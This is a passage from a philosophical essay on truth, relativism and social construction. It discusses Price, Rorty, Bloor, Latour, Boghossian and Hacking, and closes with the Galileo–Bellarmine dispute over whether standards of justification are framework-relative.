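Price thinks this answer helps him, because if a community without the third norm would not be making assertions, the norm could hardly matter more to practice. He adds that many thought experiments describe something impossible, and that we learn from them by asking why it is impossible.

This seems right as a reply to the claim that truth makes no practical difference. But Rorty could still say that the Mo'ans lack something other than truth. He describes it as the habit of trying to get others to make the same noises they do. This might be a norm of agreement, which would bring us back to justifying our beliefs to an audience.

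Price's account of how a norm of truth could begin helps show why it isn't just a norm of agreeing with one's community. He suggests that early speakers would have had to use existing forms of reward and blame to praise those they agreed with and criticize those they didn't. Each speaker would criticize from their own view of the facts, so a single dissenter could criticize everybody. When Barry Marshall told other doctors that they were wrong about ulcers, he was in the minority, and most of his audience thought their view was well justified. A norm that required only agreement with his profession would have counted against him, but the norm of truth allowed him to hold that the whole profession was mistaken.

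In the 2026 essay, Price compares his story to what Bernard Williams called an "imaginary genealogy", a fictional account of why people would come to need a concept. Williams gave one for truthfulness but declined to give one for truth. He thought the concept of truth was the same always and everywhere, and agreed with Davidson that nobody could define it. Price answers that a genealogy is not a definition, and that our ancestors before language did not have the concept, so it must have a history. His story gives us no reason to distrust the concept and, if anything, vindicates it by showing what we would lose without it. The story does not show that some property beyond the practice of correcting each other about the world makes our assertions true, and Price doesn't want it to.

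### What Rorty conceded to Ramberg

Rorty had by then made some concessions to another sympathetic critic, the philosopher Bjørn Ramberg. Their exchange, published in 2000, was about Davidson, whom Rorty admired but suspected of giving truth too much importance. Davidson thought that the idea of a mistake depends on a triangle formed by two creatures and something they both respond to. For example, if two people usually shout when they see a snake, and one of them shouts when there is no snake, they can treat that shout as an error.

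Ramberg argued that a person can count as describing something only if other people can see them as capable of error, and therefore as knowing some truths. So Rorty needed the idea of getting things right, and he could use it without returning to the idea that sentences mirror reality. Penelas (2026), in *Ramberg on Rorty's final vocabularies*, describes this as a point Rorty could accept without giving up any of his position.

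Rorty agreed. *Remnants of Representationalism* (Rydenfelt, 2026) quotes him as saying that he had been right to criticize attempts to define truth as accurate representation of reality's intrinsic nature, but wrong to go from there to "a denial that true statements get things right". He now thought pragmatists were right that what we talk about depends on what is useful for us to talk about, and realists were right that "most of what you talk about you get right".

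People have the concept of a weed because they want to get rid of certain plants, and a society that ate bindweed might not call it a weed. But once a gardener has the concept, "There are weeds among the lettuces" is true or false depending on what is growing there.

Rorty still held that there was no "search for truth, as distinct from the search for happiness". By happiness he meant getting more of the things people hope to get by developing new ways of describing the world. He said that different vocabularies pick out different causal patterns, and that the pattern picked out by talk of positrons is no more real than the one picked out by talk of Zeus. In his view, the two differ only in how useful they are for human happiness.

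Before this exchange, Rorty held two of the five claims, fallibilism and justification relativism. He was not a truth denier, because he gave examples of true statements, and his remarks about the world being out there don't fit fact constructionism. Truth relativism is harder to rule out, because he wrote in 1998 that he could not give any content to "non-local correctness of assertion". If "correctness" means truth, this is truth relativism or close to it, but if it means justification, he was restating the view he had always defended. The second reading fits better with his reply to the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who had accused him of "socializing" truth. Rorty said he was denying that anything makes statements true, not claiming that social approval does.

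After the exchange he still held the same two claims, but it became much harder to call him a truth relativist. If "There are weeds among the lettuces" gets the lettuce bed right, it does so whatever another community thinks of the evidence. His remark about Zeus still sounds like fact constructionism, but he describes both patterns as causal patterns in the world, which our vocabularies make us notice but do not create.

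### What the concession left open

Rydenfelt's essay appears in the same 2026 collection in Ramberg's honor as those by Price and Penelas. Rydenfelt calls Rorty's change of mind striking but thinks the resulting position is unstable. It assumes that choosing a vocabulary, which we do by judging its usefulness, is separate from choosing between theories within that vocabulary, which we do by judging the evidence. Rydenfelt argues that nobody can keep these choices separate, and cites the American philosopher W. V. Quine. Quine regarded both physical objects and Homer's gods as things that people posit to make sense of experience. He believed in the objects and thought it a scientific error to believe in the gods, because positing objects had worked better for organizing experience.

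Rorty's own example supports this objection. Hospitals locate tumors with scanners that detect the radiation produced when positrons meet electrons. Talk of positrons is useful there because certain claims about positrons are right, and we couldn't measure the vocabulary's usefulness separately from the truth of what is said in it. Talk of Zeus may have been useful for other purposes, such as keeping a city united, but it doesn't follow that Zeus throws lightning.

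Rydenfelt also argues that if usefulness decides between vocabularies, and prediction is a large part of usefulness, then the physical sciences will usually win, which would give science the privileged position that Rorty wanted to avoid. Rydenfelt recommends following Dewey, who thought that people could also test claims about what is good or wrong against experience.

Rorty used Davidson's ideas about community against Price, which Price finds ironic because Ramberg had criticized Rorty for misunderstanding those ideas. Davidson wrote that a community of minds is the basis of knowledge. Rorty took this to mean that our knowledge of other people's beliefs comes first and the rest of our knowledge depends on it. Ramberg answered that no kind of knowledge comes first, and that knowledge requires several creatures who describe a world they share and interpret one another's descriptions of it.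 On this reading, people who justify their beliefs to each other are already talking about something other than their audience, and they can all be wrong about it.

Voparil (2026), in *On Not Selling Human Freedom Short*, is more sympathetic to Rorty but thinks the concession left a gap. Davidson said that his norms were only conditions for understanding thinking creatures, and Ramberg agreed that nobody could use them as guides to behavior. Perhaps most of a detective's beliefs must be true for us to understand her at all, but she can't use that to work out who stole the necklace. This helps explain how Rorty could admit that true statements get things right and still deny that truth was a goal.

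Jürgen Habermas asked what reason people would have, on Rorty's view, to seek agreement outside their own group. If "true" means only "justified to us", and we are already satisfied with our beliefs, there seems to be nothing to gain from a stranger's opinion. Voparil answers that Rorty had a moral reason. Rorty wanted to "moralize" truth, and thought being rational was largely a matter of enlarging the group of people whose views we take seriously. On Voparil's account, argument should aim at understanding other people more than at defeating them, and we improve our beliefs by listening to those we have ignored.

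This ideal is attractive, but it gives only part of the reason for listening. Suppose villagers have drunk from the same well for years, and the water passes all their usual tests. A stranger says it contains arsenic. Respect for the stranger is a reason to hear him out, but it would be an equally good reason if he were recommending a recipe. The possibility that he is right about the water gives the villagers another, more urgent reason to listen.

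## Are scientific facts made by societies or found?

The arsenic in a village's well seems to be there whatever the villagers think, but their coins are money only because people accept them as money. If everyone stopped accepting them, the coins would just be metal disks. Marriages, governments and private property also exist only because people treat them as existing. Fact constructionists think that facts about arsenic are more like facts about money than they seem.

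The biologist Richard Dawkins once said that no one is a social constructionist at 30,000 feet. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, replied that Dawkins has money in his pocket at that height, and that money is socially constructed. Hacking, who recounts the exchange, thinks both men argued against views their opponents do not hold. Nobody doubts that money is a social product, and constructionists do not think most of what scientists say is false or expect airplanes to fall out of the sky.

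### Facts that depend on us

The philosopher John Searle explains social facts with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". A printed piece of paper, for example, counts as a ten-euro note in the countries that use the euro. Its physical properties alone don't make it usable as money. People give it that power by collectively accepting rules about money. Searle calls such facts institutional facts and contrasts them with brute facts, such as the fact that there is snow on Mount Everest, which would hold even if there were no people.

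Statements about institutional facts are true or false in the ordinary way. "There is a ten-euro note in Ana's purse" is true if and only if her purse contains one, and everybody can be wrong about it. A forged note is still a forgery even if every shop and bank in Europe accepts it. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Searle mentions the opposite case, a genuine bill that falls through a crack in the floor of the printing works. That bill is money even though nobody ever treats it as money, because people accept the general rule about which pieces of paper count.

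Baghramian, in *Constructed Worlds, Contested Truths*, concludes that there can be absolute truths about money or universities even though both depend on human intentions. She is less satisfied with Searle's account of how people accept rules together. He denies that shared intention reduces to what each person intends and treats it as another brute fact, which looks like a device to save his realism. This gap in his theory of institutions is no reason to doubt that a forged banknote is forged.

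Sally Haslanger, in *Ontology and Social Construction* (1995), distinguishes two kinds of social construction. A thing is *causally* constructed if social factors helped create or shape it, and *constitutively* constructed if we have to mention social factors to say what it is. Dairy cows are causally constructed because farmers bred them, but they would still exist if all people vanished. Landlords are constitutively constructed because being a landlord consists in having a legal relation to tenants, so a landlord who outlived everyone else would no longer be one. Haslanger wanted to show, among other things, that constructed categories can be fully real, as when a tenant has to pay rent whether or not they believe in landlords.

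People also know how others classify them and can change in response, as the women who learned to present themselves as refugees did. Hacking calls this looping. Quarks, the particles that make up protons, do not react to what physicists call them. This is one reason it is easier to believe that society helps to make a kind of person than that it makes a kind of particle.

### Constructing an idea and constructing a thing

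Theories about quarks are plainly human products, since scientists write them in human languages and follow rules that their institutions approve. Boghossian defines a socially constructed *fact* more strictly, as one that necessarily could have obtained only through the contingent actions of a social group, that is, actions the group need not have taken. The fact that a note is worth ten euros meets this definition, but the fact that water contains hydrogen does not seem to, although chemists had to do much work before anyone could state it.

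Learning that people with particular interests constructed an idea sometimes gives a reason to reject it, but not always. Hacking compares two books by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. One is about the accuracy of nuclear missiles, and readers finish it thinking that the standard measures of accuracy reflect the interests of the weapons designers and officials who used them, which gives readers a reason to reject those measures. The other is about the statistics that Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed in Victorian and Edwardian Britain, partly to serve their interest in eugenics. Readers of that book do not stop using correlation coefficients, and MacKenzie never suggested that they should.

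### The strong programme

In the 1960s the University of Edinburgh set up a Science Studies Unit to broaden the education of its science students. David Edge, a former radio astronomer, ran it, and he hired people who had some scientific training. David Bloor had studied mathematics, philosophy and experimental psychology, Barry Barnes had been a research chemist, and Steven Shapin had worked in genetics. Bloor gave their approach its name, the strong programme, and in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976) he set four requirements for the sociology of knowledge:

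- Causality: it should look for the causes of beliefs, which need not all be social.
- Impartiality: it should explain true beliefs as well as false ones, and rational beliefs as well as irrational ones.
- Symmetry: it should use the same types of cause to explain both.
- Reflexivity: its explanations should also apply to sociology itself.

Earlier sociologists had mostly left the natural sciences alone. Mannheim, who considered every party's thought ideological, described physics as direct progress toward a single correct system. On that approach, a sociologist could explain why people had believed in witches, but their belief in gravity needed no such explanation because it was true.

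The history of ulcers shows how symmetry changes a historian's explanation. A conventional historian might say that doctors blamed stress and acid out of professional habit, and later accepted the bacterium because of the evidence. A historian who follows Bloor would look for habit and evidence in both cases. Doctors had evidence for the older theory, since drugs that reduce acid helped their patients. Marshall had to overcome the profession's habits before his evidence could convince anyone, so a historian also needs to explain how he did it.

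Critics often took symmetry to mean that the world has no effect on what scientists believe, which Bloor calls a "completely indefensible reading". A symmetrical historian should still recognize that bacteria in stomach samples were among the causes of Marshall's belief in them, whereas no witch ever caused anyone to believe in witches. This difference fits Bloor's requirement as long as seeing things, or seeming to see them, is a type of cause that historians can use to explain both kinds of belief.

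Kusch, in *Relativism in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge Revisited*, points out that relativism is both a method and a doctrine in this school. The method includes impartiality and symmetry. The doctrine appears in a 1982 paper by Barnes and Bloor, who see no sense in calling a standard or belief "really rational" if that means anything more than that people somewhere accept it as rational.

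### What Bloor says he rejects

In *Interview with David Bloor*, Briatte (2007) asked Bloor what kind of relativist he was. Bloor answered that all relativists reject absolutism, and that absolute knowledge would have to be true without qualification, known with certainty, and completely stable and eternal. Scientific theories, he said, are open to revision and break down at some point, and nearly all of them get some things right and some things wrong. He was impatient with people who say that everything is a matter of opinion, or that something "might be true for you but it's not true for me".

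Bloor's list covers three of the usual senses of "absolute": truth without qualification, certainty and permanence. It leaves out independence from any framework, which is what absolutists and relativists usually disagree about. The geologist with the three-billion-year-old rock could accept everything Bloor says about scientific theories and still believe that truth is independent of any framework. Yet by the definition in the interview, this geologist is a relativist, and so is practically every fallibilist.

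Bloor might not mind that consequence. He thinks relativism is the scientific attitude, and he admires the physicist Philipp Frank, who defended it in those terms. But Bloor moves too quickly from saying that no theory deserves complete certainty to saying that we have to accept some form of relativism. He also confuses permanent belief with permanent truth. If physicists revise a theory, their belief has changed, but it doesn't follow that what was true about the world has changed too. Bloor also says that theories get things right "to a certain degree of approximation", which they can do only if there is something for them to approximate.

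Briatte also asked about equal validity, which Boghossian attributes to the strong programme. Bloor called it "a fantasy construction in the minds of the critics". He suggested that the critics had misread a demand for "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs. He pointed out that the symmetry requirement presupposes that some beliefs are true and others false, so in his version it implies that equal validity is wrong.

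That answer shows that Bloor does not treat all beliefs as equally true. It does less to answer Boghossian, who is objecting to a view about ways of knowing. If standards are only ever locally accepted, it is hard to see what could make a laboratory a better source of beliefs than an oracle, except by the standards of people who already prefer laboratories. So the interview alone commits Bloor to little more than fallibilism, but the 1982 paper commits him to justification relativism. He is not a fact constructionist. He says that whether an independent material world exists is a separate question from relativism, and he accuses both his critics and Bruno Latour of confusing the two.

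Bloor disagrees with Collins on that separate question. Collins compared science to seeing pictures in a fire, and thought sociologists should give the world no larger role in their explanations than the fire has in the pictures. Bloor calls this "methodological" idealism because Collins recommends it as a way of doing research and need not deny that the world exists. Bloor thought such views had given scientists an excuse for the "Science Wars" of the 1990s, in which the physicist Alan Sokal and others attacked many different authors as relativists without distinguishing much between them.

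### The hormone

From 1975 to 1977 Latour observed a laboratory at the Salk Institute in California, much as an anthropologist might observe a village. He and Steve Woolgar described the laboratory in *Laboratory Life* (1979), originally subtitled *The Social Construction of Scientific Facts*. Jonas Salk, the institute's founder, wrote an admiring if bemused preface.

Latour and Woolgar's main example is the hormone thyrotropin-releasing factor (TRF), which the brain uses to control the pituitary gland, which controls the thyroid. For years two competing groups, led by Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally, tried to determine its structure. A brain contains so little TRF that Guillemin's group had to process tissue from hundreds of thousands of sheep to obtain about a milligram. In 1969 the groups established that TRF was a chain of three modified amino acids, and Guillemin and Schally later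 shared a Nobel Prize. Chemists already knew the structure when Latour arrived at Guillemin's laboratory, so he and Woolgar reconstructed the search from papers and interviews.

Latour and Woolgar studied how the wording of claims changed. At first a chemist might write that somebody's results suggested TRF could contain certain amino acids, and rivals might answer that the sample was impure. As the doubts disappeared, scientists dropped the qualifications, and eventually textbooks gave the formula without mentioning who had found it or how. Latour and Woolgar argued that scientists then reversed the order of events. The statement had come out of a long dispute, but it now appeared to describe an object that had existed all along, and people cited that object to explain why the dispute had ended as it did.

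Latour and Woolgar did not deny that facts and reality exist. They argued that a fact's "out-there-ness" results from scientists' work and therefore cannot explain that work. They also objected to the word "discovery" because it implies that the objects already existed before scientists revealed them.

Hacking thinks Latour and Woolgar were right on one point, that we should not explain a belief by saying that it is true. If someone asks why cosmologists believe in the big bang, we can list the evidence, such as the background radiation that the theory explains, but we should not add "and it is true" as a further reason. Likewise, no chemist could settle the TRF dispute by appealing to the real structure of TRF, because that was what they disagreed about. Hacking adds that a determined opponent of constructionism could accept this. He is uneasy about saying that a statement "becomes" a fact,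 since he thinks facts are timeless, though he admits that most people are less fussy.

The argument shows when chemists became entitled to say that TRF had a certain structure, not when TRF came into existence. In Haslanger's terms, the purified sample and the later synthetic version are causally constructed, like dairy cows, because the laboratory produced them. But TRF itself can be defined without mentioning chemists. The researchers were grinding up sheep brains because they thought the hormone was already in there, and if it wasn't, it is hard to say what they extracted.

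### The pharaoh

Latour addressed the question of what existed before a discovery more directly in the case of Ramses II. In 1976 the pharaoh's three-thousand-year-old mummy arrived in Paris, where specialists examined it and diagnosed tuberculosis. But Robert Koch discovered the bacillus that causes tuberculosis only in 1882. In a review of Boghossian's book in The New York Review of Books, Searle quotes Latour as saying "Before Koch, the bacillus had no real existence". On that view, saying that the bacillus killed Ramses would be as absurd as saying that machine-gun fire did.

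Searle replies that Koch discovered the bacillus, whereas somebody invented the machine gun, and that nobody can discover something that does not exist yet. This is a good reply to the sentence he quotes, but Latour's fuller account is more complicated. In *On the Partial Existence of Existing and Nonexisting Objects*, Latour (1996) does compare the diagnosis to a death by machine gun, a Marxist uprising or a Wall Street crash. He then rejects two conclusions. One is that we may never say that Ramses died of tuberculosis, and must use whatever word the Egyptians had for his illness. The other is that the bacillus was simply there all along and modern doctors revealed it.

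Latour answers that we can extend the bacillus into the past, but only if somebody does the work of bringing the mummy to a hospital, X-raying the lungs and sterilizing the bones with cobalt. He compares this with extending a fact across space, where a measurement holds in another country only if somebody takes calibrated instruments there. In his view, people who say the bacillus was always there forget this work.

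This is a sensible description of how we come to *know* what killed Ramses, since we would have no idea without the hospital. But Latour says he is giving a history of the things themselves as well as of their discovery, and the evidence is against that broader claim. According to *La tuberculose en ancienne Égypte* (2008), a medical review, ancient Egyptian remains show damage to the lungs and spine that is compatible with tuberculosis, and researchers have identified the disease in ancient samples with PCR, a technique that copies traces of DNA. The copying requires a modern laboratory, but it works only if the sample contains DNA to copy. So even if the doctors were wrong about Ramses, some Egyptians seem to have had the disease long before anyone had the concept of it.

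Baghramian points out that Latour's claim, however strange, isn't relativist. A truth relativist would say that "Ramses died of tuberculosis" is true for us and false for the Egyptians. Latour, as she reads him, treats tuberculosis as something that partly came into being through Koch's work. If that is right, it could not have killed someone in ancient Egypt, and the sentence is false, or at best indeterminate, for everybody. She compares research on a constructed bacterium to the study of stamps. Stamps exist only because of postal services, but that doesn't make an expert's claims about them true only relative to a framework. So in these passages Latour is a fact constructionist but not a truth relativist.

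### Boghossian's objections

In *Fear of Knowledge*, Boghossian argues that it makes no sense to say that people construct all facts. The first of his three objections is about causation. Mountains, dinosaurs and electrons existed long before people, so if our ways of describing the world brought them into existence, the cause came long after its effect.

Latour answers this objection in *Pandora's Hope* (1999), using Louis Pasteur's work on microbes. He proposes that a year such as 1864 has two dimensions, the year as it was at the time and the layers that later years have added to it. In 1864 many people still accepted spontaneous generation, the idea that living things can arise from lifeless matter. After Pasteur won the argument, he attributed earlier brewing failures to unnoticed microbes in the vats. The 1864 that people made afterwards therefore contains microbes, although in Latour's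 view the original did not. This lets Latour say both that scientists made up airborne germs in 1864 and that "After 1864 airborne germs were there all along". He says no cause worked backwards, because all the revising of the past happened later.

Historians do revise the past in this sense. Latour compares this to the way early Christians reread the whole Old Testament as a preparation for Christ. But rereading a text changes how people understand it, not the events it reports. Suppose a brewer's beer went sour in 1850. Pasteur's explanation was that microbes were in the vat *in 1850*. If only later textbooks put them there, they could not have spoiled the beer, and the explanation Latour is describing would be wrong.

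The philosopher Nelson Goodman offered constructionists a more promising reply. We make constellations by grouping some stars rather than others, and he thought that we make stars in the same way, by drawing certain boundaries rather than others. Rorty similarly argued that once we have described something as a dinosaur, its skin color and sex life are causally independent of our description, but until we describe it somehow, it makes no sense to say that it is "out there" with properties. On this view, people drew the lines that make it possible to count something as a dinosaur, but they did not cause dinosaurs to exist, and they can use the concept to say truly that dinosaurs lived before people.

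Baghramian thinks that Boghossian's objection misreads Goodman as saying that we literally produce objects. This reply avoids backward causation, but it gives up most of what made fact constructionism exciting. Searle points out that once we have chosen a vocabulary, we have no further say in which statements in it are true. We decided what to call a mountain, and given that decision, Everest is a mountain and not a giraffe. In a common picture of Goodman's view, the world is dough and our concepts are cookie cutters. Boghossian answers that there must then be some dough, with features of its own, that nobody constructed.

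In the objection from conceptual competence, Boghossian argues that it is part of the concept of an electron that we did not make electrons. Someone who says we did therefore shows that they haven't grasped the concept, just as someone who talks about a married bachelor hasn't grasped the concept of a bachelor.

This is the weakest of the three. The word "atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", and when physicists found that atoms have parts, they kept the word but dropped the assumption that atoms can't be divided. Constructionists can say they want to revise our concepts in the same way. Baghramian makes a similar point on Latour's behalf. Latour rejects the distinction between things that exist independently of us and things that don't, so an argument that relies on it begs the question against him. But the physicists had experiments to show that atoms have parts. The evidence on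 electrons favors Boghossian, because astronomers study light that left its source before people existed, and they explain its pattern of lines by the behavior of electrons at the source.

The remaining objection is that if a society's contingent actions are enough to construct a fact, one society could construct the fact that something happened and another the fact that it did not. Archaeologists say that the first Americans came from Asia across the Bering Strait. According to some Native American traditions, their ancestors came up from inside the earth. Boghossian quotes an archaeologist who called the Zuni worldview just as valid as the archaeological one. But if these accounts contradict each other and each society has constructed its own facts, then the same people both did and did not come from Asia.

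Constructionists can remove the contradiction by saying that people came across the strait "according to our theory" and from inside the earth "according to another theory." Searle objects that this changes the subject from how people moved across land to what archaeologists think. An archaeologist could be wrong about the migration and still be right about what the theory says.

A better reply is that no society can construct whatever it likes. Goodman required that an acceptable description cohere with firmly held beliefs and with recent observations. Andrew Pickering, a sociologist who trained as a physicist, describes research as a struggle in which scientists build apparatus, the world resists, and they adjust their theories or their machines until everything fits. So contradictory accounts would rarely both survive. This is plausible, but the scientists did not construct whatever resists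 them, so the reply answers the objection by giving up the claim that *all* facts are constructed.

### What the two sides really disagree about

Hacking thinks that behind the slogans there are three serious disagreements, on which clear-headed people may differ forever. He calls them sticking points.

The first is *contingency*, the question of whether a successful science could have turned out very differently. Pickering's *Constructing Quarks* (1984) maintains that physicists in the early 1970s could have kept their older theories and detectors, and that their work might have been just as successful without ever involving quarks. The book does not deny that there are quarks. Hacking suggests calling a science "successful" if it keeps making new predictions and retains most of the old ones that worked.

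Most physicists find this ridiculous. Sheldon Glashow, a Nobel laureate, wrote that any intelligent alien would have come upon the same system that we use to explain protons and supernovae. Steven Weinberg, who shared the prize with him, proposed a test, predicting that if we ever translate the scientific works of aliens, we will find that they have discovered the same laws. Hacking doubts that the test can settle anything, because we might refuse to accept a translation as physics unless it already resembled ours. He also quotes Richard Feynman's remark that three versions of the law of gravitation have exactly the same consequences, but are not at all equivalent when a physicist is trying to guess new laws. So theories that have the same consequences today could still lead research in different directions.

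Contingency is easily confused with the logical point that any set of observations is compatible with more than one theory. The French physicist Pierre Duhem imagined an astronomer who sees something unexpected through a telescope, and who could revise either the theory of the heavens or the theory of the telescope. Boghossian finds it absurd to call these revisions equally reasonable, because countless experiments on earth support what we know about lenses. Constructionists answer that they want to draw attention to exactly this reluctance to question accepted assumptions. Pickering later made a different claim, that astronomers can also rebuild the telescope, and that nothing settles in advance what they will do or what will work.

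Even if physics could have developed differently, that wouldn't make what physicists say about quarks any less true. Pickering's alternative physics would differ from ours without contradicting it. Similarly, a fishing community and a farming community may learn different things about the same island, all of which may be true.

*Nominalism*, Hacking's second sticking point, is a much older dispute about whether the world has a structure of its own. An extreme nominalist holds that Douglas firs share nothing distinctive except their name. Moderate nominalists think that the world is real and resists our expectations, but that all the structure we can conceive of belongs to our representations. Hacking supposes that most scientists think the world comes already structured and that their job is to find out how.

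If the nominalists are right, nobody should expect a final vocabulary, but it can still be true that the tree in the garden is a Douglas fir and thirty meters tall.

The last disagreement is about why science is stable. James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, for example, are not going to go away. Scientists usually explain this with reasons internal to physics, such as the evidence for the equations and what engineers can do with them. Constructionists think at least part of the explanation is external, such as the way universities train students or the money already invested in equipment. Latour says that he takes part in Pasteur's victory every time he eats pasteurized yogurt, and he thinks dairies, textbooks and laboratories must constantly maintain that victory.

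Both kinds of explanation can be correct. Pasteurization is common because laws and factories keep it going, but people maintain those laws and factories partly because raw milk sometimes makes them ill. How much each contributes is a factual question, and the answer may differ between germ theory and a recent result that only one laboratory has the equipment to check.

Hacking rated his agreement with the constructionists on each of the three points from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning full agreement. According to the Complete Review, he gave himself 2 for contingency, 4 for nominalism and 3 for stability. He gave Thomas Kuhn a 5 on all three. Kuhn, a historian, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that science advances partly through radical breaks rather than by steadily approaching the truth.

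## Are standards of justification valid only within a framework?

Kuhn thought that scientists on opposite sides of a revolution use circular arguments, because "each group uses its own paradigm to argue in that paradigm's defense". A paradigm, in his sense, is roughly the theories, methods and model achievements that a scientific community shares. Such circular arguments can persuade people, but they can't compel anyone who has not already accepted the paradigm.

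Foucault, Lyotard, Rorty and Bloor came close to saying that standards of evidence in general are valid only within a framework. Their defenders offer this view, justification relativism, as the reasonable alternative to denying truth, but it might still be false. If it is true, even the standards by which courts treat fingerprints as better evidence than tea leaves are correct only within a framework.

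### The problem of the criterion

Sankey (2011), in *Epistemic relativism and the problem of the criterion*, compares Kuhn's circle with one that Sextus Empiricus described in antiquity. A tower can look round from a distance and square from close up. To decide which appearance to trust, we need a criterion, such as "trust the closer view". Sextus asked why anyone should accept the criterion. We might answer that closer views have usually been right, but to know this we already needed a way to tell true appearances from false ones. If we used the same criterion, our argument is circular. If we used a different one, it needs a defense too, and so on without end. If we adopt a criterion without defending it, we have given no reason for it. Sextus concluded that we should suspend judgment.

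The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who revived the problem of the criterion in the twentieth century, expressed it as two questions: what do we know, and how do we decide whether we know it? We seem to need an answer to each before we can answer the other. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion*, Chisholm saw only three responses. A particularist starts from cases, such as knowing there is a table in the room, and looks for a rule that fits them. A methodist starts from a rule, such as "trust only the senses", and uses it to decide the cases. A sceptic says nobody can answer either question. Chisholm thought all three responses beg the question, including scepticism, which merely assumes that we can't answer one question without the other. He preferred particularism because it at least lets us make progress.

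A relativist can also use Sextus's argument. If nobody can justify any standard without a circle, a regress or a bare assumption, then no standard seems better justified than any other. The sceptic infers that no belief is justified, while the relativist infers that beliefs are justified only by the standards in use where people hold them.

This argument doesn't depend on showing that standards differ. Sankey describes a dispute between the philosophers of science John Worrall and Larry Laudan. Worrall feared that relativism would follow if the methods of science changed over time. Laudan answered that even if everyone had always used the same methods, we could still ask what justified them. Histories of changing standards, like Foucault's, make that question harder to ignore, but if Laudan is right, they don't by themselves show that justification is relative.

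### Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine

Rorty's example in *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979) was the dispute over whether the earth goes round the sun. In 1610 Galileo announced his telescope observations, including moons circling Jupiter. Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, the most important theologian in Rome, warned him not to treat Copernicus's theory as the literal truth, because the Bible says that the sun moves. Rorty argued that we consider Scripture a bad source of evidence about the heavens because Galileo won the argument and we inherited his standards. He denied that any "objective" standard had required people to adopt them.

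Bellarmine did look through the telescope, although in a well-known version of the story, which Boghossian repeats in *Fear of Knowledge*, he refused. Kusch, in *Boghossian on Epistemological and Moral Relativism*, quotes a letter of April 1611 in which Bellarmine told the Jesuit mathematicians in Rome that he had seen "some very marvellous things concerning the moon and Venus". He asked for their honest opinion of the new observations.

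The observations of Venus were the most important for the dispute. Seen through a telescope, Venus has a full cycle of phases, as the moon does, which indicates that it goes round the sun. This was evidence against the ancient system of Ptolemy, in which Venus and the sun each go round the earth. But the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had proposed a system in which the planets go round the sun while the sun goes round a stationary earth. His system predicted the same phases as Copernicus's, so the observations were not evidence for one over the other.

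Vanrie and Van Dyck (2021), in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Galileo*, point out that Galileo didn't answer this difficulty in his main defense of his position, a 1615 letter to the Grand Duchess Christina. He wrote only that new observations were making the Copernican view "truer and truer".

### Can either side defend its principles?

Boghossian sets out the disagreement as a list of principles. Galileo relied on three of them, and Bellarmine is supposed to have added a fourth:

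- Observation: if something looks to be so, and the circumstances are suitable, that gives a person some justification for believing it.
- Deduction: if a person is justified in believing one thing, and another fairly obviously follows, the person is justified in believing that too.
- Induction: if a person has often enough seen one kind of event follow another, the person is justified in believing that it always does.
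- Revelation: for some subjects, including the heavens, a person has some justification for believing what the Bible presents as the word of God.

Bellarmine could defend Revelation by quoting the Bible, but Galileo would not have accepted that. Galileo could show that a telescope is trustworthy by pointing it at a distant ship and waiting for the ship to arrive, but he would then have to rely on his own eyes. He could argue that induction will keep working because it always has, but that argument is itself an induction. Any proof that deduction is sound has to use deduction.

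On Boghossian's reconstruction, the relativist then argues roughly as follows:

1. If there were framework-independent facts about what justifies what, people could come to have justified beliefs about those facts.
2. They cannot, because everyone's defense of their own standards is circular.
3. So there are no such facts, and justification is always relative to a system of standards.

An absolutist could reject the first premise and say that there are such facts but nobody can know them. Boghossian thinks this kind of absolutism would be of little interest, so he attacks the second premise. He argues that people are entitled to use the standards they have without justifying them first, since otherwise nobody could justify anything. They have to defend those standards only if they encounter an actual rival that is coherent and has achievements impressive enough to raise a legitimate doubt.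 Until then, he sees nothing wrong with a circular defense.

Boghossian also denies that Bellarmine had such a rival system. Bellarmine used his eyes to read the Bible and to see that the sun was shining. He expected the Bible to say the same thing the next day, and he deduced from it what the heavens were like. If he trusted his eyes about the sun, he needed a good reason not to trust them about how the heavens are arranged. Boghossian thinks a coherent system can apply different principles to two subjects only if it recognizes a relevant difference between them. So either Bellarmine's system was incoherent, or Revelation was not one of its basic principles. If Revelation was not a basic principle, Bellarmine thought there was ordinary evidence that God had inspired the Bible, and Galileo could have argued with him about that evidence.

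### Weighing one principle against another

MacFarlane answers in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes* that principles like these support only provisional conclusions. A straight stick looks bent in water, but past experience with sticks suggests that it is straight. The two principles conflict here, yet nobody thinks it incoherent to accept both.

MacFarlane thinks that even Deduction can lead us to unjustified beliefs. In a large lottery, we are justified in believing of each ticket that it will lose. It follows that no ticket will win, but we are not justified in believing that. So a system is incoherent only if its *final* verdicts conflict. Someone who accepts Revelation can weigh it against what they see. They might, for example, demand many more observations before accepting a generalization that contradicts the Bible.

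In *Replies to Wright, MacFarlane and Sosa*, Boghossian (2008) says that MacFarlane misread him. He agrees that provisional verdicts can conflict, but his complaint was that Bellarmine arbitrarily gave priority to Observation for things on earth and to Revelation for the sky.

Vanrie and Van Dyck went to the letters to find out whether the line was arbitrary. They found that Bellarmine drew it between what people could observe directly and what he thought no observation could settle, rather than between earth and sky. Astronomers had long known that incompatible models could fit the same observations, and most in the sixteenth century doubted that they could ever discover the true arrangement of the heavens. Bellarmine accepted direct observations, such as those of the phases of Venus. On questions he thought observation could not settle, he followed the early Church Fathers where they agreed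 on how to read the Bible, as the Council of Trent had recently required.

Galileo also believed that whatever the Bible says is true and that only its interpreters make mistakes. His rule was that nobody should commit the Church to a reading of Scripture on any matter that experience and reason might one day settle. Bellarmine accepted something like this rule. He wrote in a letter of 1615 that, given a true demonstration that the earth goes round the sun, people would have to say they had not understood the passages that seemed to deny it. But he very much doubted that one was possible. So the two men disagreed about whether astronomers could ever settle the question. Vanrie and Van Dyck think that neither could defend his answer without assuming it, and that there is no absolute fact about which of them proceeded more rationally.

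This history is a good answer to the charge that Bellarmine's standards were arbitrary, but it also weakens Rorty's example. Bellarmine and Galileo shared a Bible, a telescope and most of their rules, so they were hardly working in different frameworks. An absolutist can say that the correct standards did not settle the matter in 1615, just as good traffic laws may leave a driver free to choose between two equally quick roads.

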